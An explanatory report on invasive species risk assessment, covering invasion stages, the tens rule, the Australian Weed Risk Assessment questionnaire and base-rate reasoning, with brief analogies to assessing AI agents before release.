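# Forecasting harm from capable agents by unanticipated routes: what invasive species risk assessment offers AI threat assessment

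## What has to be forecast, and how an invasion unfolds

Invasive species risk assessment is the practice of predicting whether a plant, animal or microbe will do damage in a region where it has never lived. Governments use it to decide which foreign plants nurseries may import, or which insects farmers may release against a weed. It draws on invasion biology, the branch of ecology that studies species people have moved, deliberately or by accident, beyond their native range.

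The decision whether to let a species in usually has to come before anyone has seen how it behaves in its new surroundings, because removing a population that already breeds in the wild is expensive and often fails. Once there, the species eats what it finds and lives where it can, and it may do harm by steps that nobody listed beforehand. The same difficulty arises when somebody must decide in advance whether to admit any agent, living or artificial, that finds its own way through an environment.

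The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) lists what a full prediction requires: the characteristics of the species, the event that brings it in, where and when it arrives, whether it can establish itself and spread, and the harm it would do. The harm is especially hard to predict because some insects and plant diseases cause so little damage in their native range that biologists have ignored them, yet they may devastate related plants elsewhere.

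### Two meanings of "pathway"

Invasion biologists mostly use "pathway" for the way a species travels, such as ballast water or the plant trade. Writers on AI risk more often use it for a chain of events that ends in damage. The meaning varies even within ecology. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) uses the word both for a means of dispersal and for a species' progress from native to invader.

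To avoid confusion, this report uses separate terms for arrival and harm. An *arrival pathway* is the way a species reaches a new region. A *route to harm* is the chain of steps by which an agent, biological or artificial, causes damage, and an *unlisted route* is one that no assessor had written down before it occurred. The distinction matters in practice because a port can close an arrival pathway by treating all ballast water, even if no one knows any of the routes to harm.

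### The stages of an invasion

For years plant ecologists described invasions as a series of barriers, while most animal ecologists described them as a series of stages. Blackburn and colleagues merged the two. In their scheme an invasion has four stages, with six barriers distributed among them:

- **Transport:** the species crosses the geographical limits of its native range.
- **Introduction:** it gets out of captivity or cultivation. Many accidental arrivals skip this barrier because nobody ever confined them.
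- **Establishment:** individuals survive and reproduce, for enough generations that the population sustains itself.
- **Spread:** the population disperses, then copes with conditions that differ more and more from those at the landing point.

The glossary entry *invasion stages* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, gives the same stages and barriers. Failure at any barrier ends that attempt, but a later release of the same species can succeed where an earlier one died out, as eventually happened with starlings in New York.

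The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, shows why the scheme applies to populations rather than whole species. In Britain, escaped cage birds soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock bred from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida, the birds multiplied and spread widely, then declined for reasons nobody has established. The outcomes differed even though the budgerigar's *traits*, the properties of the species itself such as its diet or rate of reproduction, were much the same in all three places.

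The brown treesnake completed every stage of invasion. It is a slender, nocturnal climber native to eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and northern and eastern Australia. Around 1949 it reached Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, most likely as a stowaway in salvaged war materiel shipped through the port at Manus Island, off New Guinea. Earlier genetic work, which *Genomic structural variation rescues a classic biological invader from a population bottleneck* (2026) reviews, suggests that ten or fewer snakes founded the population, all from Manus. Introduction did not require an escape from captivity, because the snakes went directly from the cargo into the countryside near the naval port.

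Establishment was the unlikely stage, because success there depends strongly on propagule pressure, meaning the number of individuals released and the number of separate releases, and there were only a handful of stowaways. The population was inbred, but it grew and then spread to the far end of the island, about 37 kilometres from where people had first noticed it. When the population peaked in the 1980s, good habitat probably held more than 100 snakes per hectare, compared with an average of about two for large snakes elsewhere.

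By then Guam's forest birds were nearly gone. Biologists had considered disease and pesticides, but neither fitted the pattern. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) brought together the evidence implicating the snake. The snake's range had expanded as the birds' ranges shrank. Snakes also raided bird-baited traps heavily where birds had declined, and hardly at all where bird numbers were stable. The National Research Council would class this as explanation, which identifies why something happened, rather than prediction, which estimates its likelihood beforehand. Even the explanation took decades, although the harm was already visible.

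The snake also does harm by routes other than eating birds. Snakes climb power lines and short-circuit them; the Guam Power Authority counted 44 outages from this cause in 2025, according to Discover Wildlife. They also bite infants asleep in their cribs, and doctors have put at least ten infants on ventilators or other life support. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* (2017) examines how the loss of the birds affects the forest. Of the roughly 45 native tree species in the islands' main undisturbed forest type, about 70 percent depend mostly on birds to disperse their seeds.

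No one had assessed the snake before it reached Guam, so the invasion was not a failed forecast, but it suggests what a forecaster in 1949 would have faced. Anyone who knew the snake's diet could have foreseen that it would eat birds, though perhaps not on that scale. Electrical faults would have been much harder to guess. The snake's record would not have helped, because it had no known history of invading anywhere else. The US Geological Survey's *What is the brown treesnake?* reports that no invasive population was discovered beyond Guam until 2020, when one was found on nearby Cocos Island.

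Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave harm out of their scheme. A species can do damage without establishing, as a single fox did on Garden Island in Western Australia. Some widespread species appear to be benign, though they caution that this is often because nobody has looked properly. A forecaster has to include harm, and so needs *impact* as a fifth stage, which sometimes comes before the species establishes.

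What counts as harm depends partly on who is asked. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) describes two spinefoot fishes that have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock but also rank first in Cyprus' fisheries by both volume and value of catch. The paper also reports long lags before effects become visible, so a species with no record of harm may not have been observed for long enough.

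### From stages to a probability

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, here the species itself. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is, in a particular place, with how bad it would be. The stages supply a way to work out the likelihood. Write T, I, E and S for passing transport, introduction, establishment and spread, H for harm, and read the vertical bar as "given". If harm comes only after spread, then

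P(H) = P(T) × P(I | T) × P(E | I) × P(S | E) × P(H | S)

Nothing here requires the stages to be independent of one another. It does require that each factor describe the species that passed the stage before, which is why Blackburn and colleagues insist on comparing successes with failures at the same stage only. To allow for cases like the fox, one sorts species by the furthest stage *k* they reach, and adds up the chance of harm in each group:

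P(H) = Σ P(furthest stage is *k*) × P(H | furthest stage is *k*)

The last term accounts for nearly all the harm from the treesnake. A pathogen can kill soon after it arrives, so for it the early terms may matter just as much.

Because the first formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result, even if nobody understands the others. Errors multiply too, so an assessor who puts two of the factors five times too low gets an answer 25 times too low. Something close to this seems to have happened with the best-known numbers in the field.

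### The tens rule and its tests

In the 1980s and 1990s the ecologist Mark Williamson and colleagues, including Alastair Fitter in a 1996 paper, proposed what became known as the tens rule. About one in ten transported species gets into the wild, about one in ten of those becomes established, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. About one in a hundred species that get into the wild would therefore become pests. Williamson allowed a range of 5 to 20 percent for each step, so the estimate for the last two steps combined runs from 0.25 to 4 percent.

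Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, checked the rule against all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About 5 percent had crossed to the other one. Of those that people introduced, about half established, and about half of the established species spread, so an introduced vertebrate had roughly a one in four chance of becoming invasive. Jeschke told the Cary Institute, a US ecology research centre, that the dominant figure in risk assessments at the time was 1 percent, and that it came from plants. The chance for a native vertebrate picked at random, introduced or not, was also just over 1 percent, because people had never taken most species to the other continent.

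In a later, broader test, *Tens Rule*, Jeschke and Pyšek (2018) pooled 102 tests from 65 publications. They split "invasive" into two questions, whether a species spreads and whether it does significant harm.

| Step | Tens rule | All groups | Plants | Invertebrates | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step between stages, transport to spread | 10% | – | 24% | 23% | 51% |
| Introduction to establishment | 10% | over 40% | – | – | – |
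| Establishment to spread | 10% | over 30% | – | – | – |
| Establishment to significant harm | 10% | about 25% | 18% | over 30% | over 30% |
| Introduction to significant harm | 1% | about 16% | 6% | 15% | too few tests |

They proposed replacing the rule with 50 percent per step for vertebrates and 25 percent for other organisms. They offered no new rule for harm because each group's harm figures rest on eight tests or fewer, and the tests define harm differently. The rows are also not quite consistent, since multiplying the rate of establishment by the rate of harm after establishment gives a little over 10 percent, while studies that measured the combined rate directly found 16 percent. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and some harm may occur before establishment.

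In a critique he co-wrote, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff objects that many failed introductions are never recorded, so success rates come out too high. This is a serious problem for all of these tests. Global figures support the objection. *Trends and status of alien and invasive alien species* (Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues, 2023) counts at least 39,215 alien species worldwide, of which more than 37,000 have established. That implies a success rate of about 94 percent, which is implausibly high because the list consists mostly of species that survived.

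Even allowing for this objection, the rule probably fails for vertebrates. Records of failure are best for birds and mammals, so if missing failures fully explained the high success rates, vertebrates should show the lowest rates, but they show the highest. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) recorded 165 failed amphibian introductions and 206 successful ones, which is still a success rate of 56 percent. The old figure may be about right for insects. The National Academies estimated that 10 percent of introduced insect species establish, compared with about 33 percent of insects carefully chosen as biological control agents.

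Any single percentage also depends on the place and period. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a species is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the United States than in Liechtenstein, and that success rates rise with time and further introductions. This variation is now fairly well measured for plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) studied 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary of their study by the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center, reports that a global average of 17 to 25 percent of established plants become invasive. The rate was as high as 33 percent on tropical islands and as low as 7.2 percent on some mainlands.

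These percentages are estimates of the *base rate*, the share of all candidates that turn out to be harmful before any test is applied. The base rate depends on which candidates one counts. About 6 percent of introduced plants do significant harm, compared with about 18 percent of established plants, so a border official who uses the second figure to judge a shipment of seeds will overestimate the risk threefold. The base rate also largely determines how many false alarms a screening test produces. It does not measure how severe the harm from a single invader can be. One lineage of chytrid fungus, for example, threatens many amphibian species around the world.

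### The same decision about an AI system

A company that releases an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, faces a similar decision. It can test the agent before release, but only in settings that its staff thought to build. After release, the agent meets software, people and other agents that no test included, and users give it tasks that nobody foresaw. Assessors usually begin with a *threat model*, a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources. A threat model is a good guide to the routes to harm that it describes, but it gives no direct warning of others, and assessors would like to know whether another method could provide one.

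They also divide what a biologist would call traits and surroundings into capability, propensity and affordance. *Capability* is what a system can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. *Propensity* is what it tends to do, such as how often it exploits that flaw when nobody asked it to. *Affordance* is what its tools and access allow, and a system without a network connection can exploit very little. It is unclear whether methods built for snakes and weeds carry over to such systems. Much of their success depends on records of what earlier species did in other places and on barriers that stop many potential invaders, and AI agents may have neither.

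## Judging a species by its traits before it arrives

*Trait-based screening* means deciding whether to admit something by scoring its properties and record, without tracing how it would do harm. An official screening a foreign shrub this way needs to know only what sort of shrub it is and how it has behaved in other countries, not whether it would shade out seedlings or poison cattle.

The best-known tool of this kind is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire that Paul Pheloung, Peter Williams and Stephan Halloy set out in a 1999 paper. Officials have used it to assess proposed plant imports since 1997. People brought most Australian weeds into the country on purpose, for gardens and farms, as Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) note in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*.

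### The 49 questions

The questions fall into three groups. Thirteen concern history and geography: whether people have domesticated the plant, how well its home climates match those of the region at risk, and whether it has become a weed elsewhere. Twelve concern undesirable traits, such as thorns, toxicity or a tendency to form thickets. The remaining 24 concern biology, including how the plant reproduces, how its seeds travel, and how well it survives cutting and herbicide.

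The assessor answers almost every question with yes, no or don't know. Most answers add or subtract one point, though some count for more. A plant gains five points for being aquatic and loses three for being highly domesticated. An unanswered question normally scores zero, but the assessor has to answer at least ten: two on history and geography, two on undesirable attributes and six on biology.

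For questions about weediness elsewhere, the assessor multiplies the points by a factor that depends on the climate match and the quality of the climate data. When both are high, the factor is two, so a record of damaging natural areas is worth four points. A clean record lowers the score only if the plant has had opportunities to escape. A plant that people have introduced repeatedly but that has never established loses two points, while one that nobody has moved loses none.

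As summarized by CAST (2016), a US agricultural science council, the recommendation is to permit the import if the total score is below 1, forbid it if the score is above 6, and forbid it pending further study if the score is from 1 to 6. Regulators can change these thresholds according to how much risk they will accept.

The designers set the cutoff scores using a trial on 370 species in Australia. No serious weed scored 0 or less, and 7 percent of the harmless plants scored above 6. Lowering the rejection cutoff by one point would have reduced the share of plants left between the cutoffs from 29 to 22 percent, but it would also have raised the share of harmless plants rejected from 7 to 15 percent.

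Even so, 29 percent is a lot of undecided cases. In 2004, Curtis Daehler and colleagues published a version of the system adapted for Hawaii and other Pacific islands. It added a secondary screen for plants scoring 1 to 6, a short decision tree that mostly reuses answers already on the form. For a tree, the outcome depends on whether it tolerates shade or forms dense stands, whether birds or wind carry its seeds, and how soon it matures. For a herb, it depends on whether it is a known weed of cultivated land, and whether it forms dense stands or is avoided by grazing animals.

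Plants with the same score can end up in different categories. The Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment Project's *Download Assessments* gives both *Abelmoschus manihot*, a relative of okra, and the white fir a score of 1, but lists the first as "Low Risk" and the second still as "Evaluate". Hawaiian scores run from −14 to 32, according to Plant Pono, the website that publishes them. In an example from Daehler's slides at CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's college of tropical agriculture, frangipani scores −5 despite its toxic sap.

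### Scoring one shrub

Asian melastome is a shrub that grows to about two metres and has berry-like fruit that birds eat. It is native to Vietnam, southern China, Taiwan and nearby regions. Chimera (2021) assessed it for Hawaii in *Melastoma septemnervium*. He answered 34 of the 49 questions and rated both the climate match and the quality of the climate data as high, so the points for being a weed elsewhere count double.

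| Answers that changed the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Tolerates a broad range of climates; lives in tropical or subtropical regions | +2 |
| Has established outside its native range (1 × 2) | +2 |
| Is a weed of natural areas (2 × 2) | +4 |
| Has a weedy relative in the same genus (1 × 2) | +2 |
| Tolerates shade; forms dense thickets | +2 |
| Produces viable seed; hybridises naturally; regrows from fragments | +3 |
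| People spread it by accident and on purpose; birds spread it; seeds survive the gut | +4 |
| Produces seed in very large numbers | +1 |
| Wind does not disperse its seeds | −1 |
| Herbicides control it well | −1 |
| **Total** | **18** |

The shrub scores 18, far above the rejection line. Eight of those points come from three answers about weediness elsewhere, and without them it would still score 10.

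A few of the 49 questions cover specific routes to harm, such as poisoning animals, causing allergies or feeding wildfires. Each is worth one point, and the melastome scored on none of them. One harm in Chimera's evidence is not on the form. The shrub and its relatives displace much taller native trees and drop leaf litter that decays quickly, so the forest stores less carbon. Nobody would have needed to foresee this to keep the plant out.

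The example is a weaker forecast than it looks, though, because the assessment came 93 years after botanists first collected the plant on Kauai in 1928. The evidence that it establishes abroad and damages natural areas comes from Hawaii itself, so an assessor working before it arrived would have had to answer no to both questions. The assessor could still have counted a weedy relative, because a close relative infests farmland in Malaysia. The plant would then have scored 12 points, provided the assessor could have found all the biological answers in the literature of the time, but some of those answers probably came from watching the invasion.

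The blanks on the form also show how much it leaves to the assessor's judgement. A global compendium lists the shrub as a weed of pastures, but Chimera did not count it as an agricultural weed because nobody had quantified the damage. He also left open whether it poisons neighbouring plants, since the laboratory evidence concerned a related species. Another assessor might have answered yes to both. The National Research Council warns more generally that experts with identical information can differ over how threatening a species is.

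### Testing the scores against known invaders

Researchers test such a system by scoring plants already in a region as if they had not yet arrived, then comparing the scores with what happened. They cannot admit dangerous plants and wait several decades for the results.

In the Australian trial, six scientists scored species they knew, ignoring how those species had behaved in Australia. Twelve scientists then ranked the plants, which gave 139 serious weeds, 147 minor weeds and 84 non-weeds. The system accepted none of the serious weeds and 16 percent of the minor ones. These results are probably too favourable, because the designers chose the cut-offs to fit the same 370 plants.

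Researchers later tested the system in other regions. In Hawaii, Daehler's team scored about 200 plants and compared the results with the opinions of 18 botanists and weed scientists (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2003). The scores matched the experts' opinions for 95 percent of the plants they called major pests and 84 percent of those they called harmless.

*Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared the scores of 158 species from 52 plant families with documented invasions in Florida. With the secondary screen, the system rejected 92 percent of the invaders. It accepted 73 percent of the non-invaders, wrongly rejected 8 percent and left 19 percent for further evaluation. It was equally accurate for invaders of natural areas and of farmland.

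The same team then compared the Florida results with those from New Zealand, Hawaii, Hawaii with other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic and Japan's Bonin Islands in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008). CAST reports that the system identified 82 to 100 percent of the major invaders across the regional tests. This is the best evidence for trait-based screening, because a points scheme tuned to Australian weeds kept most of its accuracy in central Europe and on subtropical islands. Users there usually changed little more than the wording of a few questions on climate and soil.

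The tests in Australia and Hawaii relied on experts to decide which plants were invaders, which is a weakness. Those experts had presumably read much of the same literature on weeds that the assessors used to fill in the form, so some of the agreement may come from shared sources. Some plants classed as non-invaders may also not have spread yet. More than three quarters of the plants in the Australian trial were weeds, a far higher share than among ordinary imports, and the percentages have to be interpreted differently when invaders are rare.

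Experience at the border cannot settle the matter. If officials turn a plant away, nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless.

Trait-based assessments can rate ordinary crops as high risk. In *Predicting Biofuel Invasiveness*, Smith, Tekiela and Barney (2015) scored 40 species for the continental United States: 16 candidate biofuel crops, 14 ordinary crops and 10 plants that had become invasive after farmers introduced them. They expected the ordinary crops to score low. The Australian system rated 34 of the 40 species as high risk, which must include at least eight of the ordinary crops, and its newer US counterpart rated 28 as high risk. Both systems rated alfalfa, rice, canola and barley as high risk. Cereal rye scored about as high as kudzu, a vine that has overrun parts of the southeastern United States.

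This is probably because breeders and weed scientists look for many of the same traits, such as vigorous growth and tolerance of varied climates. A crop that people have planted worldwide for centuries has also had many chances to escape and be listed as a weed. This may not matter much for familiar crops such as barley, which people can judge without a questionnaire. It matters a good deal for new crops, because the score may not separate a useful plant from a destructive one.

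Crops also change after they are assessed. Barney and DiTomaso (2008), in *Nonnative Species and Bioenergy*, assessed giant miscanthus, a tall biofuel grass, as a sterile hybrid. A score for the sterile plant does not apply to the fertile line that now exists. Smith and colleagues report that this line can produce an estimated 1.3 billion spikelets, the small flower clusters of a grass, per hectare per year.

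### Which answers do the predicting

The Australian trial shows roughly how much each group of questions contributed. Points for history and geography alone had a correlation of 0.62 with the scientists' rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Points for biology reached 0.50, those for undesirable attributes 0.44, and all 49 questions together 0.69. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the 13 history and geography questions account for about 38 percent and the full set for about 48 percent. The other 36 questions add only ten percentage points, partly because plants with the biological traits of weeds also tend to have a history as weeds.

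Much of the system's success comes from climate and *invasion history*, meaning whether a species has already become invasive outside its native range. New Zealand is about to rely on them almost entirely. The Department of Conservation's *Weed risk assessment* (2026) describes a planned ranking with three inputs: how well a plant's present range matches the climate projected for 2070, how many scientific publications call it a weed, and how many verified records of it exist worldwide. The ranking does not use traits such as seeds or thorns. It covers establishment and spread but does not predict impact.

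A history of invasiveness is also useful in models that derive their weights from data. Cynthia Kolar and David Lodge built such models in 2002 for fishes introduced to the North American Great Lakes, using decision trees among other methods. A decision tree splits the species into two groups on one characteristic, then splits each group on another, until most species in each final group have the same outcome, either establishing or failing. A tree can therefore count a trait only when a second trait is present, which a simple sum of points cannot do. According to the summary in *Species invasiveness and community invasibility of North American freshwater fish fauna* (Su, Mertel and colleagues, 2023), fishes that established tended to grow fast, tolerate wide ranges of temperature and salinity, and have a history of invasiveness.

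More recently, Julissa Rojas-Sandoval and colleagues at the University of Connecticut adapted algorithms that astrophysicists use to classify galaxies. They trained the algorithms on three sets of data, covering plants' biology, habitat preferences and invasion history. UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions* reports an accuracy of over 90 percent. A record of causing problems in several places was again one of the best predictors of invasiveness. The number of generations in a growing season and the ability to reproduce in more than one way, for instance by both seeds and cuttings, also helped predict it.

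This result does not show that the algorithms are more accurate than the questionnaire, because a single accuracy figure usually mixes both kinds of error, whereas the 92 percent in Florida refers only to invaders. The work so far covers Caribbean islands, and Rojas-Sandoval says that other regions may need their own models. The algorithms are more likely to improve consistency and speed than accuracy, since a trained model gives the same answer each time for the same data.

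Even a history of invasion elsewhere does not prove that a species will invade a new region. The National Research Council notes that some species with such a history have entered the United States repeatedly without yet becoming a problem there.

### A species with no record

Assessors can't use invasion history to judge a species that nobody has moved before, as was the case with the brown treesnake when it reached Guam. On the Australian form, "no" and "don't know" both score zero for most of the questions about weediness elsewhere, so a plant that has never been moved gets the same score on those questions as one that botanists have checked and found not to be weedy. A little-studied plant would presumably score low on two of the three inputs to New Zealand's ranking, simply because few people have written about it or collected it.

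The nearest substitute on the form is the question about weedy relatives, which is worth at most two points. An AI developer might similarly look at how earlier models behaved. The rest of the plant's score has to come from climate and its own traits.

*A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability but Pronounced Variability* (Klonner, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) tested how well traits can predict whether a plant becomes invasive. The study covered 1,402 non-woody plants native to Austria, 305 of which had become invasive elsewhere in the world. The researchers tried to distinguish these 305 from the rest using 14 characteristics, from life span and pollination to height and habitat, without using invasion history as a predictor. Their best model explained about 46 percent of the variation. Invaders more often came from nitrogen-rich sites, from farmland or waste ground,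 and from low altitudes. Reproductive traits were almost useless as predictors.

Some of that 46 percent probably reflects human transport more than ability to invade. The best predictor was whether a plant grows in the lowlands, which the researchers had included partly as a sign that people might accidentally transport it. Plants that are very common in Austria were also more likely to be invasive, perhaps for a similar reason. The "non-invasive" group includes plants that may never have left Europe, and nobody knows how those would behave abroad.

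The 305 invaders varied more in their traits than random samples of the same size from the whole set. The researchers had also expected invaders to resemble one another, which would have made them recognisable. Klonner and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on circumstances, and that assessments based on trait profiles will face uncertainty that is hard to reduce. There seem to be many ways to be a successful invader, and a checklist can describe only some of them.

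Human use of a species is also associated with how widely non-native fishes spread. Su and colleagues used the traits of fishes to model how many of more than 1,800 US watersheds each species lives in as a non-native. Their model explained 42 percent of the variation. The number of eggs per female contributed most, with 29 percent of the model's explanatory weight, followed by an index of how much people use the species, with 24 percent. Both ranked ahead of body size and life span. The effect of egg number was nearly flat up to about 1,000 eggs, rose steeply, and levelled off beyond 100,000. The common carp, which eats almost anything, has established in 1,126 watersheds, while the great snakehead, a large predator with a narrower diet, has established in one.

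For an unfamiliar species, traits are moderately informative, and some apparent trait effects reflect how often people release the species. Biology is sometimes enough for rejection, as it was for the melastome. A plant with no record and four fewer trait points than the melastome would have scored 6 and gone into the middle category.

### Traits that help at one stage and hinder at another

Adding everything into one total assumes that a trait has the same effect at every stage of an invasion. Moodley, Geerts and colleagues (2013), in *Different Traits Determine Introduction, Naturalization and Invasion Success In Woody Plants*, tested this on the Proteaceae, a family of mostly southern-hemisphere shrubs and trees that includes proteas, banksias and macadamias. People have moved at least 402 of its 1,674 species to new regions. Of those, 58 have become established but not invasive, and eight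 have become invasive.

The researchers used the Australian species to build one model of the step from introduction to establishment and another of the step from establishment to invasion. Large seeds and resprouting after fire made establishment more likely, while small seeds and regrowing from seed after fire made invasion more likely. A large native range helped at both steps. The most influential factor at the second step, whether people plant the species as a hedge or windbreak, again partly reflects human behaviour.

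An assessor who gave points for small seeds would therefore be right about one stage and wrong about another, and the two effects could cancel out in a total score. The models were not strong, explaining 12 percent of the variation at the first step and 36 percent at the second. Eight invaders, all Australian plants that have invaded South Africa, are also very few to generalise from.

Moodley and colleagues think that such correlations have little predictive value unless the assessor understands the cause. Their example is a root-rot fungus, *Phytophthora*. Susceptible species rarely established, and none became invasive, because the fungus kills them. An assessor who knows this can check whether a plant with no record resists the fungus, and make a reasonable prediction from that.

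The US successor to the Australian form partly separates the stages, with one score for establishment and spread and another for impact. The assessor also rates the uncertainty of each answer, and a computer simulation turns those ratings into a range around each score. The guidelines from USDA APHIS, the agriculture department's plant and animal health agency, include a logistic regression that converts the scores into probabilities and a secondary screen for undecided cases. In the test on crops, the US version still rated cereal rye above kudzu.

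### From plants to fish, and what assessors use now

Assessors now use versions of the Australian questionnaire for much more than plants. *Invasive species risk assessment in practice* (Canavan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 107 people who assess non-native species. They had used 46 different tools, at least 16 of which were the Australian system or derived from it. The US weed assessment and the Fish Invasiveness Screening Kit, both derived from the Australian system, had the most users. Experts have used the fish kit for 1,973 assessments of 372 kinds of fish across 45 countries.

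The answers date from late 2020 and early 2021, and the tools have changed since then. A single kit for all aquatic species has effectively replaced the fish kit and four others, and developers later adapted it for land animals and land plants.

*Traits related to biological invasion* (Emiljanowicz, Hager and Newman, 2017) examines whether a questionnaire built for plants should work for other organisms. Much of the first group of questions carries over almost unchanged, since climate match and a history of invasion elsewhere are as relevant to a fish or a beetle as to a plant. These questions also accounted for most of the questionnaire's predictive power in Australia. But questions about nitrogen fixation, seed banks and herbicide resistance do not apply to fish, so the designers of a fish version have to choose new traits, assign points to them and set new cut-offs. Evidence that the plant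 version works in Florida or the Czech Republic does not validate those choices, so each new version needs its own tests against species known to have invaded or failed to invade.

A kit for another group could still appear accurate only because of its questions about a species' history. Checking this would require scoring the species again with those answers left blank, which would also be the fairest test of how any of these tools would perform on a species with no record.

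The Australian form was meant to take a day or less, but the practitioners in the survey typically needed weeks to months per assessment with the tools they used. They recorded their uncertainty in about 93 percent of cases. Many were not specialists in the task. Forty-four percent had done fewer than ten assessments in three years, and nearly three quarters wanted training or certification for assessors.

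They drew on 107 databases, nearly all of them public. Canavan and colleagues warn that some of these are out of date, and that much of the information in them cannot be traced to any evidence. This is a particular problem for invasion history. The *Global Compendium of Weeds*, one such source, supplied part of Chimera's evidence on weediness, and Klonner and colleagues used it to decide which Austrian plants counted as invasive. An error in the compendium can therefore affect both a prediction and the test of that prediction.

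Most respondents worked mainly on plants, and few on microbes. Many microbes are hard to detect or to identify by species, so assessors have difficulty even before they reach the first question.

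## Rare invaders, false alarms and the choice of threshold

Most of the plants in the Australian trial were weeds, but probably only a few percent of the plants that importers propose are. At that rate, even an accurate test rejects more harmless plants than weeds.

Suppose officials assess 1,000 species, of which 2 percent would be harmful, and that their test catches 90 percent of the harmful species and clears 70 percent of the harmless ones. These rates are close to the Australian questionnaire's record in Florida, provided officials also keep out the plants it leaves undecided.

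| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Accepted | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 312 rejected species (5.8 percent) are harmful. The test is still useful, because 2 of the 688 accepted species (about 0.3 percent) are harmful, compared with 2 percent of all the species tested.

### Bayes' theorem at the border

Bayes' theorem gives the result for any base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful species that the test rejects, and *f* for the share of harmless species that it rejects by mistake. A fraction *s* × *b* of all candidates is both harmful and rejected, and a fraction *f* × (1 − *b*) is harmless and rejected. The chance that a rejected species is harmful is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

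P(harmful | rejected) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)] = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.294) = 0.058

The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the test, the odds that a species is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The test rejects 90 percent of harmful species and 30 percent of harmless ones, so a rejection triples the odds to 3 to 49. A rejected species would be more likely harmful than harmless only if the first rate were more than 49 times the second.

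If the test caught all 20 invaders, the harmful share of the rejected species would rise only from 5.8 to 6.4 percent. Cutting mistaken rejections from 30 to 5 percent of non-invaders would raise it to 27 percent. The share therefore depends heavily on how officials treat undecided plants. In Florida the questionnaire rejected only 8 percent of non-invaders outright. If officials turned away only those plants rejected outright, about 19 percent of the rejected species would be harmful at a 2 percent base rate.

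The 2 percent is uncertain. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the Weed Risk Assessment system* counts nearly 29,000 introduced plant species, of which about 3,300 have established in the wild and about 500 are noxious weeds under state or territory law. Those noxious weeds are 1.7 percent of the introduced species, but the law lists only some of the plants that do harm, and others may not have spread yet. Of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia for grazing, a much higher share, 13 percent, became weeds.

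### When to ignore advice

The pasture figures appear in Carey Smith's 1999 master's thesis, *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, which applied the base-rate argument to the Australian system. Smith compares the problem to forecasting rain. If it rains on 1 percent of days and a forecaster is right 90 percent of the time, most forecasts of rain will be wrong, and people would do better to ignore them unless they are extremely averse to getting wet.

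For plants, Smith assumed a base rate of 2 percent and a system that was 85 percent accurate for weeds and non-weeds alike. Out of every 1,000 species, the system would reject 164, and 17 of those 164 would be weeds. For more than half of its rejections to be correct, it would need to be over 98 percent accurate. Even at a base rate of 5.6 percent, the highest Smith thought likely for deliberate imports, it would need to be about 94 percent accurate.

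Smith and two supervisors, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune, published the argument the same year in *When to ignore advice*. They claimed that an official who is told a plant will probably become a weed may do better to let it in anyway if weeds are rare enough and the damage from one weed is not much greater than the value of a useful plant. On the thesis figures, following the advice keeps out 17 weeds but also 147 harmless plants, so the advice is worth following only if a weed does at least eight or nine times as much damage as a harmless plant does good.

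The ecologist Michael Crawley had called attempts to predict invasions futile, yet the questionnaires kept proving highly accurate in tests. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, points out that both can be true, because when invaders are rare, a questionnaire can classify most species correctly even though most of its alarms are false.

Lonsdale also doubts the accuracy figures. Researchers sometimes drop species about which too little is known, which border officials cannot do. Researchers also tend to take answers about vigour and seed production from places the plant has already invaded, where it may have left its pests and diseases behind. An assessor judging a new import would know only how it behaves in its native range. Both practices probably make the tests look more accurate than they would be in use.

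### Setting the threshold by cost

A test can be useful even if a high share of its alarms are false. Many people would accept sixteen unnecessary evacuations to escape one flood. The test's usefulness depends on how the loss from one invader compares with the benefit from one harmless species.

Let *L* be the net loss from admitting one harmful species and *B* the benefit from admitting one harmless one. Turning away the 312 species in the example avoids a loss of 18*L* and gives up a benefit of 294*B*. It therefore pays when

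*L* / *B* > 294 / 18, or about 16 to 1

Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*, derived a similar rule for a single plant and estimated its terms in dollars. They would reject a plant when its chance of becoming invasive exceeds the benefit of trading in it divided by the loss from an invasion. They assume that even an invasive plant earns its sellers something, which moves the break-even point in the example slightly, to about 17 to 1.

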